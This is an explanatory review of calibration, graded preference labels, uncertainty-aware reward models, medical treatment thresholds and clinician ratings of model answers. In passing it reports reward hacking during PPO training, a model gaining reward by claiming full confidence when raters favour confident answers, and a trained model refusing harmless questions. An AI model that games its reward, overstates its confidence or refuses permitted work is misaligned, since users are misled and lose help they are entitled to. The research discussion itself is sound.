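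*AlphaBet* (2026) tested this by training GLM-4.5-Air to forecast events with and without the division, using the Brier score in one pair of runs and the logarithmic score in another. With the division, both scores got progressively worse and the forecasts became too extreme, while accuracy stayed about the same. Damani and colleagues left the division out of their training. The calculation assumes that all the answers in a group forecast the same event, so the effect may differ for ordinary questions, where a group contains both right and wrong answers.

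### When the outcome is a human preference

Damani and colleagues' proof works for any yes-or-no outcome, including whether a rater prefers an answer. With that outcome, the best policy is to give the answer the rater is most likely to choose and to state the probability that the rater will choose it. The stated confidence is then calibrated to preference, and users can't tell from it, or from a preference model's predicted win rates, whether the answer is true.

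Raters who judge each answer separately and sometimes make mistakes do less damage if their mistakes are consistent. Suppose they accept 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. The chance of acceptance is then 0.3 + 0.6p, where p is the model's probability that its answer is right. A model that is 10% sure therefore earns the most reward by stating 36%, and one that is 95% sure by stating 87%. Both stated numbers are too close to the middle, but they are in the right order, and a developer who knows the raters' error rates can convert them back. If raters accept some kinds of falsehood more readily than others, no single conversion will work.

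A more serious problem arises if raters see the stated confidence, q. The proof assumes that the chance of success doesn't depend on q, which holds for a checked fact but not for a rater who likes confident answers. Suppose the chance of being preferred is 0.5 + 0.3q. The expected reward under the Brier version is then 2q(0.5 + 0.3q) − q², or q − 0.4q², which rises all the way to q = 1. The model would maximise its reward by claiming 100% confidence, although raters would then prefer its answer only 80% of the time. A reward that would make the model honest about facts therefore makes it overconfident even about preference. Hiding q from raters would restore the assumption, provided that the wording of the answer doesn't reveal it.

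## Statistical models of graded preferences and tolerance for error

A win label records which answer a rater preferred, but not how strongly, or how many other people would agree. Raters often record the strength of their preference too. Annotators for Meta's Llama 3 chose between four grades, from "significantly better" to "marginally better". *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that the developers then merged the top two grades and discarded every comparison given one of the lower two. A preference model trained this way has no close calls in its training data, though these are where training it to give similar scores matters most.

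Grades can make a preference model's scores more accurate, but they don't show how bad a wrong answer is compared with no answer, which sets the risk threshold t. Researchers can try to infer this comparison from the decisions people make when they are unsure.

### Turning a grade into a probability

Liu and colleagues propose telling raters what each grade means as a number. "Slightly better" would mean that 75% of people prefer the first answer, and "slightly worse" that 25% do. If Z is this share and Δ is the first answer's score minus the second's, the loss is

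−Z · log σ(Δ) − (1 − Z) · log σ(−Δ),

where σ(Δ) = 1/(1 + e^−Δ) is the win rate that the Bradley-Terry formula predicts. An ordinary win has Z = 1 and a tie has Z = 0.5. The slope of the loss is σ(Δ) − Z, so the loss is lowest when the predicted win rate equals Z. For "slightly better", that happens at Δ = ln(0.75/0.25) = ln 3, or about 1.1.

| Score gap | Predicted win rate | Loss if the label is "won" | Loss if the label is "slightly better" |
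|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1.1 | 75% | 0.29 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 0.80 |

A single win label always favours a larger gap, while the graded label pulls the gap back once it passes 1.1.

If 100 people vote on a pair of answers and 75 choose the first, the average loss over their win labels is the same as the loss with a graded label of 0.75. Liu and colleagues prove that this holds for any set of grades that matches the true share on average. Grades are less noisy, which matters because developers often collect only one vote per pair. A single vote on this pair is either 0 or 1, with a variance of 0.19, while a correct grade of 0.75 has no variance. Adding a "same" option, counted as 0.5, also reduces noise. If 80% of people prefer the first answer, raters could match that share on average by choosing "better" 60% of the time and "same" 40% of the time. The variance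 is then 0.06, compared with 0.16 for win labels.

Liu and colleagues tested this on two small preference models. They scored the answers with a much larger preference model and converted its score gaps into simulated labels, so no human supplied the grades. The table gives the small models' accuracy on RewardBench.

| Training labels | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Win or loss | 76.7% | 82.4% |
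| Three grades | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five grades | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the gain came from adding ties. In the version with five grades, "slightly better" stood for 80% instead of 75%. The simulated labels were right on average by design, so the experiment doesn't show whether real raters can use the scale correctly.

In an experiment that bears more directly on overconfidence, they trained Gemma on 32,768 comparisons and varied the proportion of ties. With no ties, Gemma ranked 94% of held-out pairs correctly, but its average loss against the larger model's probabilities was 6.48. Predicting an even split for every pair would have scored 0.69, so Gemma's predicted win rates were far too confident despite its good ranking. When a quarter of the comparisons were ties, the loss fell to 0.60 but ranking accuracy rose only slightly, so a benchmark that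 counts only correct rankings would show little of the improvement.

The definition of "slightly better" is conceptually flawed because it measures how many people agree on a preference rather than how strong the preference is. Suppose two answers are identical except that one has a typo. Nearly everyone will prefer the clean one, but only slightly. Under the proposed instructions, a rater should give it the top grade, which most raters probably wouldn't do. The instructions also ask raters to guess what other people think. Liu and colleagues defend this by analogy with a contest in which 787 people guessed the weight of an ox and their average was off by one pound. But here, averaging out raters' errors would give an estimate of what people prefer, so if most people dislike hedges, the estimate will include that dislike however many raters are averaged.

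### Learning the cut-points between grades

Developers who use grades have mostly chosen the numbers for each grade by hand. Meta tried requiring the preferred response to outscore the other by an extra 3, 2, 1 or 0 points, depending on the grade. Others have multiplied the loss by 3, 2 or 1, or assigned probabilities such as 95%, 85%, 75% and 65%. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) object that nobody knows the right values and that they need retuning whenever the grades change. They propose ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ordered categories, which learns the boundaries between grades from the data.

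The method divides the possible score gaps into intervals, one for each grade, separated by cut-points. The probability that a rater chooses a grade is

P(grade) = σ(upper cut-point − Δ) − σ(lower cut-point − Δ).

Suppose raters use seven grades, from −3 to 3, with cut-points at −3, −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 3. For a score gap of 1.1, the model predicts that raters will choose "much better" 13% of the time, "better" 27%, "slightly better" 24% and "about the same" 19%, and will prefer the other answer 17% of the time. Training adjusts the scores and cut-points together to make the recorded grades as probable as possible. The grades only have to be in the right order. Raters don't have to estimate what share of people would agree with them.

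The scale of the scores and cut-points can grow without limit. If every training comparison already falls in the correct interval, multiplying all the scores and cut-points by the same number above 1 lowers the loss further. Afsharrad and colleagues therefore penalise large cut-points, so the size of a score gap depends partly on how strong the developer makes that penalty.

They trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on two datasets with human grades, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, and tested each on two benchmarks, for 12 comparisons. The main version of ordinal regression, in which the cut-points for "better" and "worse" mirror each other, had the best average score in seven comparisons, a method with hand-set numbers in four, and another version of ordinal regression in one. The researchers used a single random seed, so some of these results could easily change with another run.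 The results modestly support learned cut-points, but less strongly than the paper's description of "consistently" competitive or superior performance suggests.

The method was better at predicting the grades themselves. On 448 test comparisons, it predicted the exact grade 29.7% of the time and came within one grade 72.5% of the time. The best results from models trained with hand-set numbers, with cut-points fitted afterwards, were 16.1% and 48.7%. The method's exact accuracy on the training data was 60.2%, so the model had memorised a good deal that didn't generalise to the test data.

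Afsharrad and colleagues also report that graded training made errors much less severe. When an ordinary Bradley-Terry model ranked a RewardBench pair wrongly, it scored the wrong answer 3.83 higher on average. With ordinal regression, the average gap was 0.50, and the number of errors fell from 433 to 282. The fall in the number of errors is a real improvement, but the fall in their size is hard to interpret, because dividing all the ordinary model's scores by 7.6 would produce the same average without changing any ranking. The penalty on cut-points shrinks scores in this way. A fair comparison would divide each model's errors by its typical score gap, or convert both to predicted win rates.

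In what may be the most informative test, the researchers moved every training label up or down by one grade at random, and the average RewardBench score hardly changed (84.6%, against 84.3% with the original labels). They suggest that the learned cut-points absorb systematic bias, but random shifts have no consistent bias except at the ends of the scale. A simpler explanation is that moving one grade never reverses the winner, and that ranking accuracy doesn't depend much on fine distinctions between grades. Replacing a quarter of the labels with completely random ones cut the score to 80.4%, and replacing half cut it to 75.7%.

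### Scores with a spread

A preference model can also estimate how uncertain its score is. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives each answer a mean score μ and a standard deviation s instead of a single number. To predict how often answer A beats answer B, the model averages the Bradley-Terry formula over a normal distribution with mean μ_A − μ_B and standard deviation √(s_A² + s_B²). If A's mean is 1.1 higher than B's, the predicted win rate for A is 75% when both standard deviations are 0, about 69% when both are 1, and about 60% when both are 3.

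The method, known as PURM, needs only ordinary labels showing which response won. If the winner has the higher mean score, a smaller spread makes the recorded vote more probable. If the loser has the higher mean score, a larger spread makes that vote more probable. Training therefore narrows the spread where the model predicts votes well and widens it where the model predicts them poorly.

When PURM supplies the reward for training a language model, it subtracts a penalty for uncertainty. Sun and colleagues found that using the standard deviation as the penalty worked less well than using the overlap between an answer's score distribution and those of other answers. The Bhattacharyya coefficient measures this overlap, and is 1 for identical distributions and close to 0 for well-separated ones. With standard deviations of 1, it is 0.86 when the means are 1.1 apart and 0.14 when they are 4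 apart. The reward is the mean score minus 10 times the average overlap with recent answers.

Average overlap is a questionable measure of doubt because it also depends on an answer's mean reward. A mediocre answer overlaps with many others even when the preference model estimates its reward with little uncertainty, while an outstanding answer overlaps with few. The penalty therefore works partly by raising the rewards of outstanding answers relative to the rest.

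PURM's uncertainty did respond sensibly to bad labels. It rose as the researchers reversed up to half of the training labels, then fell as they reversed more, because labels that are nearly all reversed are consistent again. An ensemble of five ordinary preference models did not show this pattern. PURM was also less certain about mathematics, law, Chinese and Japanese than about the kind of chat it was trained on.

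Sun and colleagues then used PPO to train a 3-billion-parameter model against several preference models. GPT-4o-mini judged whether its answers were better than GPT-4o's. With an ordinary preference model, the win rate peaked at 49.1% after 640 steps and then declined. With PURM it peaked at 54.7% after 960 steps, and the best ensemble method reached 50.3%. The model trained with the ordinary preference model had also begun refusing some harmless questions. These are peak values from individual training curves, scored by one AI judge, but they suggest that penalising uncertain scores can delay reward hacking. Sun and colleagues didn't measure whether the trained model's stated confidence matched its accuracy.

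### Predicting the share of people who prefer an answer

In *Judging with Confidence*, an AI judge writes out the probability that a randomly chosen person would prefer the second answer. The researchers compared two ways of training the judge, using 50,000 votes each. The first trained it to imitate the recorded share of votes on 5,000 prompts with ten votes each. The second used reinforcement learning on 50,000 prompts with one vote each, with a reward of one minus the Brier score. One vote per prompt is enough because the Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so predicting the true share earns the highest reward on average.

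Reinforcement learning came closer to the true shares, probably because it covered ten times as many prompts. On Gemma-2-9B, its average squared error was 0.076, compared with 0.097 for imitation and 0.084 for temperature scaling. Temperature scaling did slightly better than reinforcement learning on ECE, at 0.083 against 0.088, but much worse on a second model. The researchers used GRPO, which normally divides by the spread of the group's rewards. If they kept that step, removing it could improve the results further.

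Gemini 2.5 Flash simulated most of the voters in this study by playing randomly chosen personas, and the reported errors measure agreement with those simulated votes. The researchers also tested the judges on 1,000 comparisons with three human votes each, where the Gemma judge matched the majority 73.2% of the time, compared with 66.5% for GPT-4. Agreement with a majority doesn't show whether a prediction of 70% corresponds to 70% of people. Checking that would require many human votes per comparison.

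### Doubt about preferences and doubt about facts

All these methods represent a preference model's uncertainty about what people will choose, which differs from a language model's uncertainty about whether its answer is true. One can be high when the other is low. If someone asks for a poem, raters may split evenly between two good ones, but the language model has no fact to be uncertain about. Like a calibrated win rate, a grade, spread or predicted share can also be accurate and still reward the language model for a confident mistake that raters prefer.

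Penalising a preference model's uncertainty doesn't teach a language model to hedge. PURM's penalty depends on the answer's score distribution and doesn't compare the answer's wording with how likely the answer is to be right. If hedged answers are rare in the preference data, PURM could be less certain of their scores and penalise them more.

A better preference model can still help indirectly. More accurate reward gaps between answers reduce the reward for a small stylistic advantage. Graded labels could also record that a hedged correct answer is much better than a confident wrong one, but raters would first have to know which answer is correct and judge how much a mistake matters.

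### Treatment thresholds in medicine

Doctors face this trade-off whenever they decide on treatment before they are sure of a diagnosis. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* traces the standard analysis to a 1975 paper by Pauker and Kassirer, who asked how probable a disease must be before treatment is worthwhile.

Let p be the probability that the patient has the disease. In the notation of *The threshold model revisited*, a treated patient's outcome is worth U₁ with the disease and U₂ without it, and an untreated patient's is worth U₃ with the disease and U₄ without it. The expected values are

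treating: pU₁ + (1 − p)U₂,

not treating: pU₃ + (1 − p)U₄.

Call the benefit of treating a sick patient B = U₁ − U₃, and the harm of treating a healthy one H = U₄ − U₂. Subtracting the second line from the first gives pB − (1 − p)H. Treatment is therefore the better choice when

p > H/(H + B).

*Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* gives the same threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), so the threshold depends only on the ratio of benefit to harm. In an example from *How do physicians decide to treat*, a doctor seeing a patient with a sore throat weighs the benefit of antibiotics for a streptococcal infection against their harms. If the benefit is four times the harm, the doctor should prescribe antibiotics whenever the probability of infection is above 20%, even though many of the patients who receive them probably don't have the infection.

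The same formula gives the risk threshold for a language model. Answering corresponds to treating, abstaining corresponds to not treating, and having the right answer corresponds to the patient having the disease. B is how much better a right answer is than "I don't know", and H is how much worse a wrong answer is. If B is 1, H is the penalty t/(1 − t) derived earlier. The numbers below are illustrative, but the medical examples come from *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*.

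| Medical decision | Benefit B | Harm H | Threshold t | Equivalent penalty for a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected malaria, where delay can kill | 9 | 1 | 10% | 0.11 |
| Benefit and harm equal | 1 | 1 | 50% | 1 |
| Harm three times the benefit | 1 | 3 | 75% | 3 |
| Chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion | 1 | 19 | 95% | 19 |

The malaria case shows that abstaining is not always the cautious choice. A model that says "I don't know" to someone describing the symptoms of a heart attack may do more harm than one that raises a false alarm. In the formula, such cases make B large and the threshold t low. A developer who considers only the damage from wrong answers will set t too high.

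### Inferring a threshold from decisions

It is hard to ask people for H and B directly, because few have numbers in mind. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, study how to infer this trade-off from people's decisions, an approach called inverse decision theory. They consider someone who repeatedly makes a yes-or-no decision, such as an emergency doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. They show that any set of losses for the four possible outcomes reduces to one number, c, the same ratio H/(H + B). The best policy is to treat when the probability of a heart attack is at least c.

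Suppose an observer knows each patient's probability of having a heart attack. If the doctor treats patients at 22%, 35% and 60% but not at 5%, 11% and 18%, then the doctor's treatment threshold, c, lies between 18% and 22%. But if every patient's probability is either 0% or 100%, the doctor will treat all the sick patients and none of the healthy ones, whatever the value of c. A doctor who fears missing a heart attack would then make the same decisions as one who fears needless treatment. Laidlaw and Russell prove that no method can recover c in such cases, however many decisions it observes.

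They also calculate how many uncertain decisions are enough. To estimate c to within ε, with a chance of failure of at most δ, the observer needs

ln(2/δ)/(p_c · ε)

decisions, where p_c measures how common cases near the threshold are. If patients' probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, p_c is 1, and finding c to within 5 percentage points with 95% reliability takes 74 decisions. If cases near the threshold are a tenth as common, it takes about 740.

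An observer can sometimes find c even when the doctor's decisions are imperfect. If the doctor looks only at blood pressure and heart rate but uses them as well as possible, an observer who knows this can find c about as easily as before. If the observer doesn't know which information the doctor is ignoring, they can still find c under further assumptions, but the number of decisions needed grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. If the observer knows only that the doctor's decisions are nearly optimal, they can't find c exactly even with unlimited data.

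Developers can't estimate the threshold t from raters' choices between clearly right and clearly wrong answers. They would have to show raters answers of uncertain accuracy alongside "I don't know". A rater who accepts an answer with an 80% chance of being right but prefers "I don't know" at 60% has a threshold between the two.

To infer a rater's tolerance for error, the observer has to know the probabilities, which Laidlaw and Russell assume but acknowledge is rarely true in practice. A rater who rejects an answer might think it 50% likely to be right and have a threshold of 60%, or think it 70% likely and have a threshold of 80%. The observer can't separate the rater's beliefs from their tolerance for error using the choice alone. A developer could address this by telling raters the probability ("answers like this are right 70% of the time") or asking them to state their own. Laidlaw and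 Russell also assume that people maximise expected value, which they often don't. Their results are theorems that still need testing on raters of AI answers.

### Whether the ratings are preferences at all

These methods all assume that a rating reflects something stable, but Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many ratings don't. They draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion about ("non-attitudes") or formed an opinion on the spot from whatever the question brought to mind ("constructed preferences").

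They looked for raters who had scored very similar items more than once, and counted a difference of at least 15 points on a scale of about 100 as inconsistent. In PRISM, a dataset of ratings of chatbot answers, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, 240 of 673 (36%) were. In one extreme case, a person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In another, a person gave a harm rating of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to an equivalent request worded differently.

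For 44 of the inconsistent PRISM cases, the prompt, answer and model were identical. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as signs of confusion or inattention, and 1 as a real but unsettled opinion. The 57% classified as non-attitudes is not a share of all ratings, because the researchers classified only cases that were already inconsistent. The classification also depends on their judgement of which subjects people could plausibly have preferences about. Factual answers also received inconsistent ratings. One rater gave 89 points on one occasion and 15 on another to an accurate explanation of whether you can bury a geocache.

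In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of raters gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average, and removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that averaging ratings won't cancel out the effect of this inconsistency. This is their most worrying finding, but part of it could be an artefact of the scale. A rater who gives everything between 90 and 100 can't be inconsistent by 15 points, so people who rate everything as very harmful will look reliable. Removing any group that rates differently from the rest would also change some verdicts, even if its members were sincere.

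Several other replies limit the damage for preference models:

- Both datasets use ratings of single items, where a person's use of the scale can drift from day to day. Most preference models learn from side-by-side comparisons, which remove some of that drift. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that comparing two concrete answers is sometimes a more direct task, and that clear differences in quality probably produce stable preferences.
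- An unstable preference can still carry information. Someone who picks answer A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for it, and a score gap of 1.1 represents that well. Ghafouri and colleagues agree in the case of constructed preferences, but not when the variation comes from irrelevant wording or when there is no preference to find.
- Purely random votes shrink score gaps without reversing them. If 90% of people prefer an answer but a fifth of votes are coin tosses, the recorded share is 82%, and the gap falls from 2.2 to 1.5. The order survives, given enough data.

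The noise tests by Afsharrad and colleagues are consistent with this. If seven grades are spread evenly over 100 points, each covers about 14, so a rater whose opinion shifts by 15 points moves by about one grade. Their preference model ranked answers just as well after shifts of that size in every label, but lost accuracy when labels were completely random. Ordinary wavering is therefore probably tolerable for ranking answers, and non-attitudes are a bigger concern. A bias shared by many raters, such as a dislike of hedges, is worse than either, and consistency checks won't find it because a biased rater can be consistent.

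Nobody has yet shown that removing inconsistent ratings produces a better preference model, as Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest that developers at least repeat a small number of items, which costs little. Repeats would be especially useful for estimating risk thresholds, because Laidlaw and Russell's method assumes that each person applies a fixed rule. If a rater accepts an answer on Monday but prefers "I don't know" to the same answer on Friday, their threshold t is at best a range, and an estimate to the nearest few points would be too precise.

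## Studies of clinicians rating model answers

Clinicians should be better raters than the general public, because they can often tell whether a medical answer is right and they weigh the harm of mistakes every day. Researchers have asked them to choose between two answers, rate answers on a scale and check answers against written criteria. These judgements show what clinicians value, but not how likely an answer is to be right, and seldom how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

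### Choices and safety ratings on MOOVE

The largest collection of clinician ratings comes from the platform MOOVE (Massive Open Online Validation and Evaluation). A clinician reads a medical case and two model answers without knowing which models wrote them, picks the better answer, and rates both on several criteria from −2 to +2. A rating of +2 means strong performance, 0 means mixed or dependent on context, −1 means a problem that could mislead, and −2 means dangerous or seriously misleading content.

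In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) analysed 26,804 comparisons from at least 736 clinicians in more than 28 countries and concluded that clinicians' preferences are a poor proxy for safety. Their most direct evidence comes from 5,168 comparisons with complete data, in which they checked whether clinicians had also rated their chosen answer higher. The table gives their figures for three outcomes and shows how often the chosen answer was rated higher when the two ratings differed.

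| Criterion | Chosen answer higher | Ratings equal | Chosen answer lower | Chosen answer higher, when ratings differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% | 93% |
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% | 97% |
| Uncertainty management | 54.7% | 41.3% | 4.0% | 93% |
| Clinical reasoning | 58.5% | 39.1% | 2.4% | 96% |

Elhassan and colleagues count ties together with contradictions, and on uncertainty management they find that the chosen answer was rated no better in 45.3% of votes. They describe these votes as carrying no positive safety signal. But clinicians chose the answer they had rated worse in only 4.0% of votes, and the rest of the 45.3% were ties. When clinicians rated two answers differently on uncertainty management, they nearly always chose the better one.

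If two answers tie at +2 for harmlessness, a clinician can reasonably choose the clearer one. If they tie at −2, one still wins the vote, and a preference model trained on that vote would learn to score one dangerous answer above another. The published rates don't separate these two kinds of tie. A five-point scale also hides small differences between answers. In 80.2% of votes, the chosen answer was better on at least one criterion.

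The agreement between votes and ratings may be overstated, because the same clinician gave both and someone who has just picked an answer may rate it higher to be consistent. Clinicians also agreed with one another less about uncertainty management than about harmlessness, so some of the 4.0% may be noise. Asking one group to vote and another to rate would be a better test.

### What explains the clinicians' choices

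Elhassan and colleagues also tried to predict the votes from three groups of features. They measured success with a pseudo-R², which is 0 for a coin toss and 1 for perfect prediction. Ratings of accuracy and harmlessness scored 0.551, and "surface" features (length, clarity and completeness) scored slightly higher, at 0.588. All features together scored 0.731.

The paper takes this as a sign that presentation outweighs safety, but it is doubtful that completeness belongs in the surface group, because an answer that omits a warning sign is both incomplete and unsafe. The two groups also overlap heavily, since their separate scores add up to far more than 0.731. Adding the safety ratings to the other features raises the score by about 0.14, and adding the surface features raises it by about 0.18, so neither group clearly dominates.

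The remaining group, which recorded whether an answer refused to help or told the patient to seek urgent care, scored 0.0002. Both behaviours were rare, appearing in 1% to 8% of answers depending on the breakdown, so they could not have explained much. Even so, if 3% of pairs had contained one refusal and the refusal had always lost, the score would have been about 0.03. Clinicians were therefore close to indifferent to these behaviours on average, although they may have favoured sensible refusals and rejected needless ones, with the two effects cancelling out.

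This finding leaves open whether clinicians share lay raters' dislike of hedges. The study did not count hedges, and an answer can say "probably" without refusing or sending anyone to hospital. The ratings of uncertainty management are more direct evidence, and they suggest that clinicians like answers that handle uncertainty well, at least when a form prompts them to think about it.

### Whether preferred models are less safe

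The most preferred model, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 120B, had a harmlessness failure rate of 18.0%, where a failure is any rating of −1 or below. Elhassan and colleagues contrast this with 7.2% for "a more conservative model", which is Gemini 2.5 Flash, second in the preference ranking. The two models' Bradley-Terry scores are so close that GPT-OSS would win only about 52% of comparisons between them. The contrast shows that preference can fail to separate a safer model from a riskier one, but it doesn't show that clinicians favoured the riskier one by much.

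The paper also reports a rank correlation of −0.64 between preference and harmlessness failures, but its meaning depends on how the researchers coded preference. If higher numbers mean more preferred, preferred models failed less often, which contradicts the paper's thesis. If they used rank, with 1 for the favourite, preferred models failed more often. The paper's own table supports neither reading. Its 12 models give a correlation of only about 0.06 in size, and although the text mentions 13 models, adding one more could not raise that to 0.64. Without GPT-OSS, preferred models show a moderate tendency to fail less often (0.38), but a correlation of that size could easily arise by chance with only 11 models.

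Comparing failure rates between models is also unfair, because the models faced different cases. Five of them interpreted images of electrocardiograms (ECGs, tracings of the heart's electrical activity), and answers to the ECG cases failed on accuracy 86.9% of the time. These five models had overall accuracy failure rates between 26% and 42%, compared with 0% to 18% for the other seven. A preference vote compares two answers to the same case, so difficult cases don't lower a model's preference score in the same way. Elhassan and colleagues acknowledge the problem and warn against using their figures to rank the models by safety.

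The paper proposes a corrected ranking that reverses a vote whenever the clinician rated the losing answer higher on harmlessness or accuracy. Based on the figures above, this would change at most 6.1% of the votes with complete ratings. It removes direct contradictions but leaves ties unchanged, including those between two dangerous answers. The paper also recommends reporting failure rates for each criterion, which would be more useful.

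The models showed no sign of becoming more cautious as the cases became harder. Accuracy failures rose from 23.7% on short cases to 38.7% on long ones, yet the models abstained in 0.16% of short cases and none of the long ones. The size of the rise is uncertain because the same breakdown gives harmlessness failure rates of 22% and 37%, while no model's rate in the main table exceeds 18.0%. The two analyses must have counted failures differently.

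MOOVE's votes therefore support a narrower conclusion than the paper's title suggests. Clinicians usually prefer the answer they consider safer, but their preference doesn't show whether either answer is safe enough to send.

### HealthBench's written criteria

A checklist can address that gap because it grades each answer separately. HealthBench, a public benchmark from 2025, contains 5,000 health conversations. According to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians across 60 countries helped develop it. For each conversation, physicians wrote criteria that a grader marks as met or not met. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, so an answer can gain points for a useful statement and lose them for a harmful one.

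The points physicians assign imply a tolerance for error, even if they didn't intend one. Suppose a correct dose earns 5 points, a wrong dose loses 8, and leaving the dose out scores 0. The treatment-threshold formula gives a threshold of 8/(8 + 5), or 62%, so a model maximises its expected score by naming a dose only when its confidence is above that. With a penalty of 2, the threshold would be 29%.

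One of the benchmark's seven groups of criteria concerns hedging. Physicians also sorted conversations into those with reducible uncertainty, irreducible uncertainty or no important uncertainty. Reducible uncertainty comes from missing context or ambiguous wording, so a follow-up question could remove it. Irreducible uncertainty comes from real medical ambiguity. The distinction matters for training because a single instruction to hedge more would be wrong for at least one category. A good answer would usually include a follow-up question when the uncertainty is reducible, express doubt when it is irreducible and be direct when there is no important uncertainty.

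A later version, HealthBench Professional, covers questions from clinicians. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes its score as adjusted for length, because length can influence automated grading. Clinicians on MOOVE also tended to prefer longer answers, so a similar adjustment would make sense for preference data.

### Where physicians disagree

Physicians disagree about model answers even when they grade them against written criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) examined 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians, who used 34 criteria that apply across many conversations. Most answers had two graders per criterion, and graders disagreed on 22.5% of items. They marked criteria as met 77% of the time. Two people marking criteria as met at random at that rate would disagree on about 35% of items, so the physicians agreed more often than chance would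 predict, but not by a wide margin.

The analysis divided the variation in these judgements by source. Differences between physicians accounted for 2.4%, so few physicians were consistently strict or lenient. Differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. Neither source explained the remaining 81.8%.

Borgohain and Mariathas attribute this remainder to inconsistent judgement, but it must also include ordinary differences between answers, since some answers plainly meet a criterion that others plainly miss. The disagreement rate can be used to separate the two roughly. If two graders differ on 22% of items, the average variance within an item is half that, or 0.11, out of a total variance of 0.18. Disagreement about the same item therefore makes up about 60% of the variation, which is still a lot but less than the headline figure suggests.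 Real differences between answers account for a little over 20%.

The type of uncertainty predicted some of it:

| Type of uncertainty in the conversation | Items on which physicians disagreed |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Irreducible only | 13.4% |
| Any reducible | 28.0% |

Reducible uncertainty multiplied the odds of disagreement by 2.55, while irreducible uncertainty left them almost unchanged. The average of these three rates, weighted by the number of items, is 19.2%. The hedging criteria as a whole have the same disagreement rate, the lowest of the seven groups, so both figures appear to describe the same judgements. Physicians can evidently agree on whether an answer handled a medically unsettled question well, but they disagree more when the question left out information, perhaps because each physician imagines a different patient.

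The association may not be entirely causal, because conversations with missing information may also have criteria that are harder to grade, such as whether the model asked for the right detail. The type of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so most disagreement would probably remain even if the missing information were supplied.

How much of the rest is random is unknown, because no physician graded the same item twice. Borgohain and Mariathas cite an earlier study of breast biopsies in which pathologists who saw the same borderline slide twice repeated their diagnosis only 53% of the time. If HealthBench's graders were similarly inconsistent on borderline answers, better criteria could not bring them into full agreement. Their inconsistency would also limit how often an automated grader could agree with them. HealthBench reports that GPT-4.1 agreed with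 physicians about as often as physicians agreed with one another, between 55% and 75% of the time.

### ClinAlign's route from judgements to training

HealthBench's criteria were mainly for testing models, whereas *ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used clinicians' criteria to train them. It started with 103,575 public comparisons of model answers and used GPT-5.1 to pick out the 7,034 medical ones. Members of the public had cast the original votes, so three physicians voted again on each pair.

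All three physicians agreed on 55.2% of pairs, which works out at about 70% agreement between any two of them. They matched the original users' votes 60% to 64% of the time. Clinicians and lay users therefore prefer different answers, but physicians agreed with users only 6 to 10 percentage points less often than with each other. The comparison doesn't show whether hedging contributed to this difference.

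Next, GPT-5.1 drafted between 7 and 20 criteria for each pair, based on the physicians' majority choice. One physician corrected the draft, and if a second didn't approve it, it went back for another round. Three-quarters of the drafts passed in the first round, and none needed more than three rounds. The work took 632 hours of physicians' time and cost about $15,000. If those hours cover all the work, each example took an average of 5.4 minutes for three votes, a correction and an approval. That is about a minute per step, which is very quick for reading a medical question with two long answers, so "physician-verified" may mean a light check in many cases.

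To extend the criteria to new questions, Lyu and colleagues condensed them into general principles:

1. With physicians, they defined categories for urgency, uncertainty, the user's expertise and 21 types of task. The uncertainty categories are sufficient information, reducible uncertainty and irreducible uncertainty, much as in HealthBench.
2. GPT-5.1 assigned each set of criteria to the categories it fitted.
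3. Within each category, a program grouped criteria with similar meanings, and GPT-5.1 summarised each group in one sentence. They repeated this until only a few candidates remained.
4. Physicians edited the candidates until they agreed, which left 119 principles.

Eight of the 119 principles concern uncertainty. Under one of them, a model answering a serious question with irreducible uncertainty should state the limits of remote advice, avoid a definitive diagnosis, and suggest a concrete, low-risk way to find out more, such as a test.

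During training, GPT-5.1 classified each new question, looked up the matching principles (23 on average) and rewrote them as specific criteria. The model being trained produced eight answers, another model checked them against the criteria, and GRPO reinforced the highest-scoring answers. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B, a small open model. LLMEval-Med is a separate medical benchmark.

| Criteria used in training | HealthBench's hard subset | HealthBench overall | LLMEval-Med safety and ethics |
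|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 5.2 | 40.6 | 66.1 |
| GPT-5.1's drafts | 21.2 | 46.9 | 85.3 |
| Drafts revised by physicians | 22.9 | 51.0 | 81.7 |
| Principles, same questions | 24.4 | 51.1 | 80.7 |
| Principles, with 16,872 more questions | 27.2 | 52.9 | 87.2 |

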